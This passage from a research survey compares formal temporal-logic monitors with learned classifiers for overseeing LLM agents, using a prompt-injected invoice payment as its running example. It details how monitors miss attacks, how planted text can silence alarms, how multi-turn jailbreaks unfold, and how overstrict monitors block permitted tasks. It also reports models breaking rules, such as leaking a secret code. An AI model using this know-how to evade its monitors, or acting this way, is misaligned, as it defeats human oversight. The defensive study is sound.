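The score measures compliance with formulas written by hand from the benchmark's policy documents, not how well the formulas capture those documents. It also doesn't measure useful work, since an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. For example, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in every retail run but failed almost half the tasks.

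Customer confirmation is the weakest point. Some actions require the customer's explicit consent, which appears only in the conversation, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed` that does nothing except record approval in the trace. An agent that misreads the customer can still call this tool, and the rule then permits the action. For these rules, 100% means that the agent always recorded a confirmation, whether or not the customer gave one.

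Ferrando states the general principle that a model's claim of approval for an action is not evidence that the action was approved. In his experiments, application code validates the approval, and a claim of approval inside a tool's arguments has no effect.

### Connecting several monitors to one agent

Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, lets different kinds of monitor control the same agent and gives each only the information it needs. It translates their verdicts into a common form. In his tests, a rejection by either of two monitors blocked the tool call.

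Ferrando's example is an agent that repairs computer systems and sends reports. A temporal monitor checks that each repair follows a recent approval and a recent backup, and that the application has not labelled a report as secret. A second monitor, an ordinary program, checks each report's destination and text. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences containing 34 tool calls in total, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone missed two unsafe calls, but together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones. In one case, the application had wrongly labelled a secret report as harmless. The temporal monitor relied on that label and missed the secret, but the program found it in the text.

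In another test, approvals came from a local tool and reports went out over MCP. When the monitor covered only MCP, it missed the approvals and blocked both legitimate reports. When it covered everything but did not check which incident an approval was for, it allowed a report on one incident using an approval for another, the same mistake as letting any approval authorize a payment to B.

The connecting software is fast, adding about 0.3 milliseconds per call for the first monitor at a tool and about 0.9 for eight, excluding the time for any real analysis. Scripts chose the actions in the main tests, so the results show that the monitors work together but not how an agent behaves after a rejection. An invoice company could use the same arrangement to check payments against a temporal formula and search outgoing emails for bank details with a separate program.

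### Identifying the call that broke the rule

An operator who has to decide what happens after a block needs to know which call caused it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, obtain this from the solver. VIGIL records the run as a list of facts, translates each rule into one condition per event, and checks whether the facts and the conditions can hold together:

$$\text{facts}\land\text{conditions is unsatisfiable}\iff\text{the run breaks the rule}$$

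Suppose the invoice agent has a tool that verifies account numbers, and has used it on A. The rule requires the agent to verify an account before paying it. The agent is paying B but has verified only A, and these facts contradict the condition on the payment. The solver returns a smallest set of conditions that produces the contradiction. Here that set contains only the condition attached to pay(B, 4,800 euros), which identifies the offending call.

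VIGIL treats the trace as complete, so it infers that no verification happened if the trace doesn't contain one. If a script verifies an account internally without making a tool call, VIGIL will miss it. After a block, the application can stop the run, ask the user for approval, or restore the agent's workspace to an earlier saved state and let the agent plan again. Restoring the workspace can undo changes to files but can't reverse a bank transfer.

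Li and colleagues evaluated VIGIL mainly on 152 recorded runs, so their results show which calls it would have blocked but not whether agents would have finished their tasks after a block. Processing a run took 4.4 seconds on average. A language model took about 4.1 seconds to translate the rules into VIGIL's policy language, and the solver took 0.27 seconds to check the run. A company could translate its rules once and reuse the result.

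### When strict rules stop legitimate work

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which divides each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For invoices, the assumption could be that the register returns valid answers, and the guarantee that the agent pays only accounts found there. If something goes wrong, ContrAgent reports whether the register or the agent was at fault. Each contract also specifies whether to block a call, redirect the agent to a safe alternative or pass the decision to a person.

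Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service domains. The written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others, so the benchmark can detect a monitor that blocks too much. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and ran 40 tasks per domain.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | None |
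| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The second language model and ContrAgent were equally good at stopping forbidden tasks, but the language model also stopped three quarters of the permitted ones. The agent with the procedure in its prompt fell further behind ContrAgent when procedures were long. With ten or more constraints, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above.

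These conditions favour ContrAgent, because SOPBench supplies its procedures as graphs of constraints that a program can compile directly. A company with a prose manual would have to translate it first, and a small mistake can make a rule too strict. In one of VIGIL's false alarms, the specification restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translated rule left out "bulk", so it would have blocked a change to a single appointment.

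Even a correct block can leave a permitted task unfinished. In SOPBench's healthcare domain, completion of permitted tasks fell from 90% to 83% under ContrAgent because the agent didn't try again after a block, even though it received an explanation and was free to retry.

Passing blocked calls to a person avoids some of these losses, but it takes that person's time. If the invoice agent makes 200 legitimate payments a day and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of them, the finance lead has 2 extra requests to review. At 10% there are 20, and the finance lead may start approving them without checking the account.

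## How many violations do formal monitors catch on recorded agent runs, and at what cost?

A monitor's value depends as much on how often it fires on harmless runs as on how many attacks it catches. A finance lead can check two false alarms a day, but probably not twenty. In 2026, Kekatos and colleagues measured both rates by applying temporal rules to thousands of recorded runs. Earlier tests of the same temporal logic on agents were much smaller. For example, the evaluation of Maris, a system that calls MonPoly while agents are running, covered three applications with 20 synthetic queries each.

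### Replaying the recordings

| Benchmark | What it records | Runs used |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Assistants for banking, Slack, travel and office work, with and without planted instructions | 6,680 attacked and 123 harmless runs of GPT-4o |
| STAC | Chains of calls that look harmless one by one and end in a harmful one | 483 chains, all attacks |
| R-Judge | Agent records from many fields, labelled safe or unsafe | 301 unsafe and 270 safe records |

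A program gives each tool call a type based on words in the tool's name. For example, a call to a tool with "delete" in its name counts as destructive, and one with "confirm" counts as an approval. A monitor then checks the five general rules described earlier, each of which requires an approval before one type of risky action. An alarm on any rule flags the run.

Replay lets researchers test different rules on the same recorded behaviour. But Kekatos and colleagues did not re-run any agent, so they could measure where a monitor would have raised an alarm but not whether the agent would have finished its task after a block. The recorded agents also use old models. The main results come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and attacks on it succeeded in 28.9% of attacked runs.

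| Benchmark | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless runs or safe records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| STAC | 71.8% (347 of 483) | None in the benchmark |
| R-Judge | 23.6% (71 of 301) | 16.3% (44 of 270) |

The benign firing rate of 29.3% is uncertain because it comes from only 123 harmless runs (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). The STAC count is more reliable as a calculation because four different monitors produced the same count.

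Detection is low on R-Judge because the harm there is mostly in the content of text, such as private information or unsafe advice, which the rules don't check. Some unsafe records involve a recognisable action. In one, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The general rules missed this, but a rule written for that case, which requires consent before permanent access, caught it.

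Most of the STAC chains that the rules missed end in an action outside the five types, such as a change to a calendar. At least one was missed because the monitor counted the agent's own call to a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` as approval for the data deletion that followed.

### Why the rules mostly flag types of action

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals at all. If $approved(a)$ is never true, each rule reduces to a ban:

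$$\Box\,\forall a.\,(risky(a)\to\blacklozenge\,approved(a))\quad\text{becomes}\quad\Box\,\forall a.\,\neg risky(a)$$

A list of forbidden tool names would have raised the same alarms, without any temporal logic. How well such a list works depends on whether the agent's ordinary job includes the forbidden actions:

| AgentDojo suite | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
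| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, both the user and the attacker want the agent to move money. Each run begins with a single user message that states the task, but the five rules don't count that message as approval, so the monitor may well raise an alarm at a payment the user requested. Under the precedence formulas, a user's request can authorise a payment, and a monitor that could judge the request's scope might avoid many of these alarms. The 29.3% is therefore a result for tool-use rules that ignore the user's instructions, and the study doesn't test the order of authority.

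The results also depend on how the program assigns types. Its word list originally included "ack", meant to match tools that acknowledge something. The letters also occur in "Slack", so 595 calls that added or removed Slack users counted as approvals and silenced later alarms in the same runs. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a similar confusion over tools that only read data, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the rate of alarms on harmless runs fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. When they replaced the program's types with hand-assigned ones for 54 tools, both rates rose, to 79.9% and 43.9%, as one would expect when more accurate labels are used with rules that ban types of action.

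The same pattern holds for other models. Across the 22 sets of undefended runs that AgentDojo supplies, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs.

### Does a rule about the payee do better?

Earlier events in a run start to matter when a rule depends on who receives the money. The payee rule raises an alarm only if the recipient has not appeared earlier in the run as a sender or recipient in the account data. Kekatos and colleagues compared this rule with the general payment rule on the banking runs, and made the same comparison for emails to people outside the user's directory.

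| Single rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: anything sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule nearly halves benign firing for a modest loss of detection, but this result comes from only 25 harmless banking runs, where it raised 6 alarms and the general rule raised 11. The other models' runs give a better idea of the usual reduction. The payee rule lowered benign firing in 20 of 22 sets of banking runs and left it unchanged in the other two, but the median reduction was 8 percentage points, compared with 20 in the 25 runs above. The payee rule cannot increase benign firing because it can fire only where the general rule does.

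The remaining false alarms would be hard to remove with this rule alone. A first payment to a genuine new supplier looks the same as a payment to a fraudster, because neither account appears in the earlier data. The invoice agent's supplier register can distinguish them, as long as someone adds new suppliers before their first invoice is due.

These single-rule rates are not comparable with the rates for all five rules together. The general payment rule alone catches 79.2% of successful banking attacks, and the five rules together happen to flag the same percentage of harmless banking runs. Using the specific payment rule also reduces false alarms less in the full set, because a harmless run that no longer triggers that rule may still trigger another. When both specific rules replaced their general versions, the share of harmless runs flagged across all four suites and many models fell from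 29.0% to 24.2%, while the detection rate fell only slightly, from 69.9% to 69.4%.

### Which history can the monitor trust?

Text that an attacker plants where the agent will read it can mislead a monitor that trusts everything in its history. The repair that Kekatos and colleagues tested trusts a value only if it answers a lookup that the agent issued. With $t$ as the number that the application gives to a call, the condition for a known payee can be written as

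$$known(p):=\exists t.\,\blacklozenge\big(result(t,p)\land\blacklozenge\,lookup(t)\big)$$

The application records the lookup with an ID and attaches the same ID to its result. The monitor adds an account to its list of known payees only if the two IDs match. For the invoice agent, account A qualifies because the register returned it in response to a lookup. Account B appears only in the email, so it doesn't qualify, regardless of the email's wording. The designer still has to specify which tools count as lookups, because the agent also calls a tool to read its inbox. If that call counted, the monitor would add every account number in an email to the list.

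The repair cut the share of alarms that the planted text could switch off from 94% to zero in the banking runs and from 99% to zero in the office runs. Detection and benign firing on the original recordings did not change, so an evaluation can't distinguish a sound payee rule from an unsound one unless it includes an attacker who targets the monitor. The result covers only the kinds of planted text that the researchers tried, and the repair offers no protection if the attacker controls the register.

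Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, found a similar weakness in a different safeguard. Many databases give each record a version number that increases with every change. Before an agent's write goes through, a guard can check that the record still has the version the agent saw. The researchers replayed 3,456 proposed actions from three small models. When the guard took the expected version from the model's own proposal, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions, because a model sometimes gave a wrong version number that happened to match the changed record. No unsafe writes got through when the guard used the application's record of what the agent had read.

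### How early do the alarms come?

To prevent harm, an alarm has to come before the harmful call runs. On the successful AgentDojo attacks, Kekatos and colleagues found that a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of runs, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. The early alarms came a median of one tool call ahead. On STAC, 11.8% of chains triggered an early alarm and 61.5% triggered one only at the last step, as expected for attacks built from harmless-looking calls.

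A last-moment alarm is early enough if the monitor checks each call before letting it run. Early alarms are harder to interpret. The rules also fire on more than a quarter of harmless runs, so an early alarm in an attacked run may concern an email that the user wanted sent. Blocking that email would not stop the attack unless the alarm led someone to inspect the rest of the run, or a rule fired again at the harmful call.

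### What the benchmarks don't record

Kekatos and colleagues attribute the weak results of the general rules to the recordings, not to temporal logic. They checked how many runs contain the information that such rules need:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
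| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Clock times, state before and after, whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

Better extraction would not recover the missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message and the agent then works alone, so the user never can approve what the agent proposes. STAC has more conversation, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

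τ-bench, with its simulated customers, is very different. Its written policy tells agents to get confirmation before they change data, and its recordings average about seven user messages each. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded trajectories, the user gives permission before the agent makes a change. Rules that depend on approvals would therefore have something to check. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many they would catch. False alarms might also remain common. Agents changed data in 88.7% of the trajectories, which leaves about 36% with a change but no prior approval that the search could recognise. Some of those agents may have broken the policy, and some customers may have agreed in words that the search missed.

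For future benchmarks, the researchers propose recording twelve fields with every event. Applied to the fraudulent payment, they could look like this:

| Fields | Possible entries for pay(B, 4,800 euros) | What they allow a monitor to check |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 10:42 today | Deadlines and rate limits |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | Invoice agent, bank tool, payment | Who did what |
| `object`, `recipient` | Invoice number, account B | Whether an approval or lookup concerns this payment |
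| `source`, `trust_domain` | Inbox, untrusted | Provenance |
| `approval_id`, `session_id` | None, today's run | Approvals, and whether a payee was known before the run |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | Unpaid, paid | What the action changed |

Two related proposals would record more. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logs that reveal tampering, includes fingerprints of the documents the agent read, its code version, and who delegated to whom and with what authority, along with human approvals and effects. The delegation record would help when an invoice agent hands a payment to a second agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' actions to their origins, adds permission scope and the points to which an operator can restore the system.

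A recorded approval doesn't show that the person looked closely at what they approved. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the result still supports the earlier concern about a finance lead who receives too many requests.

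### How many alarms would be real?

In the AgentDojo recordings, attacked runs make up 98% of the total, and 98% of the flagged runs are attacked ones. Most companies would see far fewer attacks. Suppose that one run in 1,000 contains a successful attack, and that the rates of 70.1% and 29.3% carry over. The odds that an alarm is real are then

$$\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{0.701}{0.293}\approx\frac{1}{418}$$

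or about one true alarm in 420. A company with 1,000 runs a day would get some 293 false alarms daily, and would catch the one real attack about 70% of the time. If one run in 1,000 merely contains an attack, successful or not, the result is worse. The rules fire on only 34.3% of all attacked runs, hardly more than on harmless ones, so about one alarm in 850 would come from an attacked run. Kekatos and colleagues themselves regard the general rules as a way to select runs for human review, not as a basis for blocking calls.

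For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the monitor would have to raise alarms on only about 0.07% of harmless runs. The 123 harmless runs are too few to establish a rate that low. Establishing it with 95% confidence would take about 4,300 harmless runs without an alarm.

Evaluations of other detectors have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven of them and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. False alarm rates also depend on which harmless runs are tested. One detector they trained flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of those designed to resemble attacks. If 2% of runs were attacked, 11.7% of its alarms would be real with only ordinary harmless runs, and 3.9% with only harmless runs that resemble attacks. For the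 invoice agent, a run involving a supplier who really has changed banks is harmless but resembles an attack.

Nobody knows the right attack rate for a given company. On the open web, planted instructions seem to be rare. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed such instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. The 13 models they tested on pages of this kind complied in at most 8% of cases. The search relied on known phrases, so it missed instructions in unfamiliar wording. An invoice inbox is also a more attractive target than a random web page, because a message there can lead directly to a payment.

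### Newer replays and data from real use

A more detailed trace can support much better results. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) replayed recordings from two benchmarks for coding agents. Their monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It observes which files the command reads, writes or sends, and makes the effects permanent only if the policy permits them. Files carry labels such as "sensitive", which pass to any copy. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and then runs the same upload command again. The monitor allows the first upload and blocks the second.

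It blocked all 344 attacks in the test and flagged 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. At one attack per 1,000 runs, about one alarm in 47 would be real, roughly nine times the share with the five general rules. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and because Sistla and colleagues left out runs their monitor could not follow, such as those with background processes or database queries. They also left out attacks whose harm lies only in the meaning of what the agent writes.

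Part of the improvement probably comes from adapting the policy to each task. If a task required the agent to write to a protected folder, the policy for that task allowed it, whereas the five general rules make no exception for what the user has authorised. In the experiment, the researchers set these permissions from the task descriptions. In a live system, someone would have to derive them from each new request.

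The false alarms are also more defensible. In 50 of the 74 cases, the agent edited a protected file although the task didn't ask for it, and a cautious operator might want to know. Another 17 were triggered when the agent read files marked secret or sensitive. A search of a whole disk, for example, opens all the files, and the monitor treats the agent as having seen their contents.

Experiments by Zheng and colleagues show how much false alarms depend on the condition a guard checks. If a supplier's phone number changes between the invoice agent's lookup and its payment, a guard that checks the record's version blocks the payment, while one that checks only the account number allows it. In 1,600 scripted cases with similarly harmless changes, the version guard blocked 80% of the actions, and a guard that checked the relevant facts blocked none. But a guard that checks specific facts protects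 only against the hazards its designer listed, and this one missed all five kinds that the researchers had deliberately left off the list.

Field data exist for a different kind of monitor, a language model that checks the coding agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The monitor missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The 0.4% is per call, so it can't be compared directly with the 29.3% or the 4.7%, which are per run. If a session contained 50 such calls and the errors were independent, about 18% of harmless sessions would have at least one false alarm. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses the system, include a blocked action, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

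## How do formal monitors compare with learned classifiers and models used as monitors?

Anthropic's check on its coding agent is a learned monitor, meaning a trained classifier or a prompted language model that judges compliance without a formal specification. Learned monitors read text directly, so nobody has to translate the register rule into a formula or decide in advance which facts in an email matter. But their verdicts depend on the judgement of a model that may share some of the agent's weaknesses.

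### Where a model loses track of authority

To follow the instruction hierarchy, a model has to notice the relevant instructions, decide which one prevails, and act on that decision. Kariyappa and Suh classify each failure by the first step that goes wrong.

| Failure | What it could look like for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Missing an instruction | The agent overlooks the register rule |
| Resolving the conflict wrongly | It notices the rule but lets the email prevail |
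| Not carrying out the decision | It concludes that it must not pay B, then pays B |

They had a second language model judge each step of the reasoning that the tested model wrote before answering, and they gave the second model the correct resolution of the conflict. A model's written reasoning may not match its actual computation, so they treat it as fallible evidence.

In conflicts over output rules, such as casing or word counts, the type of failure changed with the length of the conversation. With no chat between the conflicting instructions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly detected both but prioritized the wrong one. As harmless chat pushed the system prompt further back, Qwen more often failed to detect the system prompt's rule. Gemma-4-31B-IT showed the same shift. In safety conflicts, by contrast, Qwen mainly prioritized the wrong instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed to carry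 out a correct decision. In one safety example, a model's reasoning concluded that its answer must not contain a secret code, but the model then wrote out its instructions as pseudocode that included the secret code.

This diagnosis is useful for repairing a model, since more training in ranking instructions won't help if the model overlooks them. A formal monitor on payments can't make the diagnosis because it checks only the call, so it would report the same violation in all three rows of the table.

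### A model that checks itself

A model can often detect a conflict between instructions even when it fails to follow the one that takes precedence. In the test where Gemma's compliance with an English-only rule fell to zero, it detected the conflict almost every time when asked only whether there was one. Kariyappa and Suh used this difference to build two monitors, both of which use the agent's own model.

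The parallel input monitor runs while the agent writes its response and checks whether the latest message conflicts with an earlier, higher-ranking instruction. If it finds a conflict, the application discards the response, adds a warning to the conversation and restarts the agent. The sequential output monitor waits for a complete draft, checks whether the draft breaks a higher-ranking instruction and, if so, has the model rewrite it.

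The output monitor was the most effective at enforcing output rules, reducing non-compliance by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It also raised Gemma's median response time on harmless requests by 48%, from 46.8 to 69.4 seconds, while the input monitor raised it by 17%. On AgentDojo, both monitors cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 3.69% to zero, and the agent completed as many of its ordinary tasks as before.

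The gains were smaller against adaptive attacks, which another model revised up to eight times after seeing the target's response. The input monitor reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. For Gemma, the reductions were 56% and 49%, and for Claude they were smaller.

The two monitors failed for different reasons. The input monitor raised an alarm in almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, but the agent broke the rule despite the warning. An application that blocked the response after an alarm could have stopped most of these attacks. The output monitor accepted most of the responses in successful attacks as compliant, so blocking wouldn't have helped.

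If a monitor raises false alarms, blocking every request it flags also stops harmless ones. For output rules, the input monitor raised false alarms on 0.2% of harmless requests with Gemma, 2.4% with GPT-5.3 and 12.2% with Claude. The same prompt can therefore produce a usable monitor with one model and a poor one with another.

The input check is poorly timed for the invoice agent because the conflict appears only when the register lookup returns, and the lookup result contains no instruction to check. The output monitor suits this case better because it would review the proposed payment with the whole conversation available. If a company uses the input monitor, the application must also hold tool calls until the check finishes, because it can't undo a bank transfer the way it can discard a draft.

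### Telling helpful instructions from conflicting ones

Many injection detectors look for any instruction in a tool's output, so they would flag every invoice, since all invoices ask for payment. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar tool that returns "use active voice for clarity", an instruction that helps the agent do what the user wants. Its classifier therefore distinguishes three kinds of input: text with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, text with one that fits the task, and text with no relevant instruction.

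AlignSentinel uses the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. Let $x$ be the new text and $s$ the higher-ranking instruction. For every pair of a token $i$ in $x$ and a token $j$ in $s$, the program collects the weights from all the model's layers and attention heads into a vector $z_{ij}$. The simpler version averages these vectors,

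$$\bar z=\frac{1}{|x|\,|s|}\sum_{i,j} z_{ij}$$

and passes the average to a classifier. The other version runs each vector through a small network before averaging, which preserves more detail and was consistently more accurate. The method works because text with a conflicting instruction tends to give less attention to the higher-ranking one.

Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o generate a benchmark with ten agents in each of eight fields, such as shopping and messaging. The AlignSentinel classifier detected conflicting instructions substantially better than earlier methods on both this benchmark and IHEval. It also did better than a version trained only to separate conflicting instructions from everything else. Helpful and conflicting instructions often use similar words, and training with a separate category for helpful instructions teaches the classifier to tell them apart.

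The choice of $s$ limits what AlignSentinel can detect. It compares a tool's output with the user's request. "Pay B" closely fits "settle today's invoices", so the classifier would probably accept the fraudulent email. A second comparison with the developer's prompt might help, but whether there is a conflict still depends on what the register contains. The method also needs a model's attention weights, which companies usually can't get from a commercial provider.

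### Checking a long list of written rules

A company manual may contain hundreds of rules, and asking a language model about each one separately takes time. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents VFM, a verifier that checks many rules in one pass. Each rule is a question about the conversation and the agent's latest output, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" VFM answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable", with a probability for each.

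VFM processes the conversation once and stores the result. It answers each question using the stored result but not the other questions, so the answer stays the same however many rules are checked. On a single H100 GPU, the four-billion-parameter version answered 1,000 questions about a conversation of about 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds. A prompted model of the same size would take an estimated 6.8 seconds.

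Language models labelled all 394,000 training examples, which contain 321,000 different questions. In a sample of 69, the labels matched the majority of three human annotators 88.4% of the time. Pitis and colleagues then trained VFM further for each benchmark.

| Test | Measure | VFM | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations under three regulations | Accuracy | 88.8% | GPT-5.4: 83.9% |
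| The same in two fields absent from the benchmark's training data | Accuracy | 77.7% | GPT-5.4: 75.5% |
| DynaBench, conversations with about 14 rules each | F1 | 0.885 | DynaGuard-8B: 0.731; Gemma-4-26B: 0.922 |

F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The comparison with GPT-5.4 somewhat favours VFM, because VFM could use the training labels to learn when each regulation counts as applicable, while GPT-5.4 had to infer this.

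VFM did worse on real conversations. In 50 recorded calls about insurance benefits, even the best fine-tuned version judged about 20% of the violations to be compliant, mostly with high confidence. A version of VFM that wasn't fine-tuned on such calls scored about as well as a program that always answers "yes". A company can add a rule by typing a sentence, but it can't assume that the verifier will judge compliance with it accurately. Pitis and colleagues recommend their verifier for monitoring and for referring cases to a stronger judge, not for enforcement on its own.

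False alarms add up over a long list of rules, much as labelling errors do over a long trace. If 100 rules each wrongly fired on 1% of harmless actions, and their errors were independent, about 63% of harmless actions would trigger at least one alarm.

### Which is better at rules about order and time?

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compared a temporal-logic monitor, TRAC, with language model judges. Both read the same logs of agents that delivered packages, cooked a meal or measured temperatures under rules such as "deliver package 2 before package 1". The judges read the rules in English, in some versions with examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour. TRAC used a language model only to label which facts held at each step. An ordinary program then checked these facts against the rules, written as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL).

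TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with a small model as the labeller, it outperformed much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that judged the logs directly.

The scoring favours TRAC, because Alamdari and colleagues defined the correct answers as the ones TRAC gives with perfect labels. A judge that understood an English rule differently was marked wrong. But some judges also received the correct facts for every step, and this didn't reliably improve their scores, so they seem to have had more trouble with the order of events than with recognising them.

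A separate experiment used events that needed no interpretation. Each step was a random event, such as a red oval next to a deer, and the model had to decide whether event B ever followed event A. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated the events, and did little better than guessing at longer gaps. The best models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps on this rule, but their accuracy fell with gap length on a complex rule with 16 alternative sequences. Accuracy fell similarly as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20. Neither more precise wording nor adding the LTL formula reliably helped. An invoice that arrives in March and is due in June leaves this kind of gap in the agent's trace, although the invoice rule is closer to the simple rule about A and B.

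The program makes no such mistakes if its labels are right, and TRAC's proof of correctness assumes that they all are. But the labels came from a model, and they were 98% to 99% accurate in the temperature tasks, 87% to 99% in cooking and only 77% to 79% in deliveries.

### Was it the logic or the memory?

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. For labelling, it uses 52 fixed text matchers and no model. The matchers search for signs such as a harmful goal, a request for steps or a refusal, and a program combines these signs into 15 facts. Ten LTLf formulas describe forbidden patterns. In one pattern, the user states a harmful goal and in the next turn asks the assistant to continue, and the assistant provides substantive help without refusing.

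On 10,075 recorded conversations, SpecGuard was compared with four open guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe messages. The table shows the guard model with the best F1 on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | SpecGuard: violations or attacks caught / others flagged | Best guard model: violations or attacks caught / others flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% / 2.8% | GuardReasoner-8B: 62.7% / 3.0% |
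| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% / 10.7% | WildGuard-7B: 48.8% / 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% / 3.6% | GuardReasoner-8B: 58.3% / 6.5% |

The guard models judged each turn separately, as designed, so they could not connect a goal in one message with help in a later one. The test therefore compares a monitor that has memory with classifiers that don't. The F1 scores previously reported for SafeDream, a learned detector that carries its estimate from turn to turn, were 0.901 on SafeDialBench and 0.904 on SafeMTData, compared with 0.962 and 0.939 for SpecGuard. SafeDream's tests followed a different protocol, but they suggest that a learned monitor with memory can close much of the gap.

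The temporal operators account for only a small part of SpecGuard's lead. With the four single-turn formulas alone, its F1 was between 0.877 and 0.975, while the best guard model on each benchmark scored between 0.652 and 0.759. Adding the six formulas that connect neighbouring turns raised F1 by between 0.006 and 0.062. One of the single-turn formulas uses a fact about the earlier conversation, so this division understates the value of history. Still, most of the lead seems to come from well-chosen facts.

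Which monitor is better also depends on how rare violations are. In the English test, SpecGuard was about 9 times as likely to flag a violating conversation as a harmless one, and WildGuard was about 54 times as likely. If few conversations contain violations, a WildGuard alarm is much more likely to be correct than a SpecGuard alarm, although WildGuard misses half of the violations. In the Chinese test, SpecGuard did better on this ratio too.

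### Point by point

| | Formal monitor | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The correct verdict, given correct facts and the right formula | None for a single case; only error rates measured on tests |
| Meaning of text | Only through facts that something else supplies | Judges it directly |
| History | Exact at any distance | Often less accurate with long gaps and many rules |
| New rules | Someone has to write a formula, and perhaps define new facts | Someone writes a sentence, though accuracy may require more training |
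| Explanation | The rule and the events that broke it | A score, a label or a written reason |
| Cost | Milliseconds on an ordinary processor, plus any labelling by a model | From a fraction of a second to a full extra model call |
| False alarms | Strict rules and wrong labels | Misread text; rates vary widely between models |
| Attackers | Must change the recorded facts or find a gap in the rules | Can also vary the wording until the model makes a mistake |

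Differences in how monitors explain their verdicts matter when a supplier or an auditor disputes a blocked payment. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a second, independent tool could check the evidence. A logical derivation passes this test, but attention maps, which AlignSentinel uses to assign its labels, do not. SpecGuard passes for the step from facts to verdict. In a test on random traces, a checking program reproduced all 1,652 explanations that accompanied SpecGuard's alarms. VFM gives a partial explanation. It ranked the violated rule first in 97.6% of the DynaBench conversations that broke one, but it doesn't identify the words or events behind its answer. A language model can write a fluent reason for its verdict, but DynaGuard also wrote reasons for calls that it wrongly blocked.

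A formal monitor's labels can also depend on wording, which qualifies the row on attackers. SpecGuard's matchers look for known phrases and structures, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help someone evade them. They tested SpecGuard on recorded conversations, not against an attacker who could see its verdicts and try again. VFM's resistance to such attackers is also untested.

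### The case for each side

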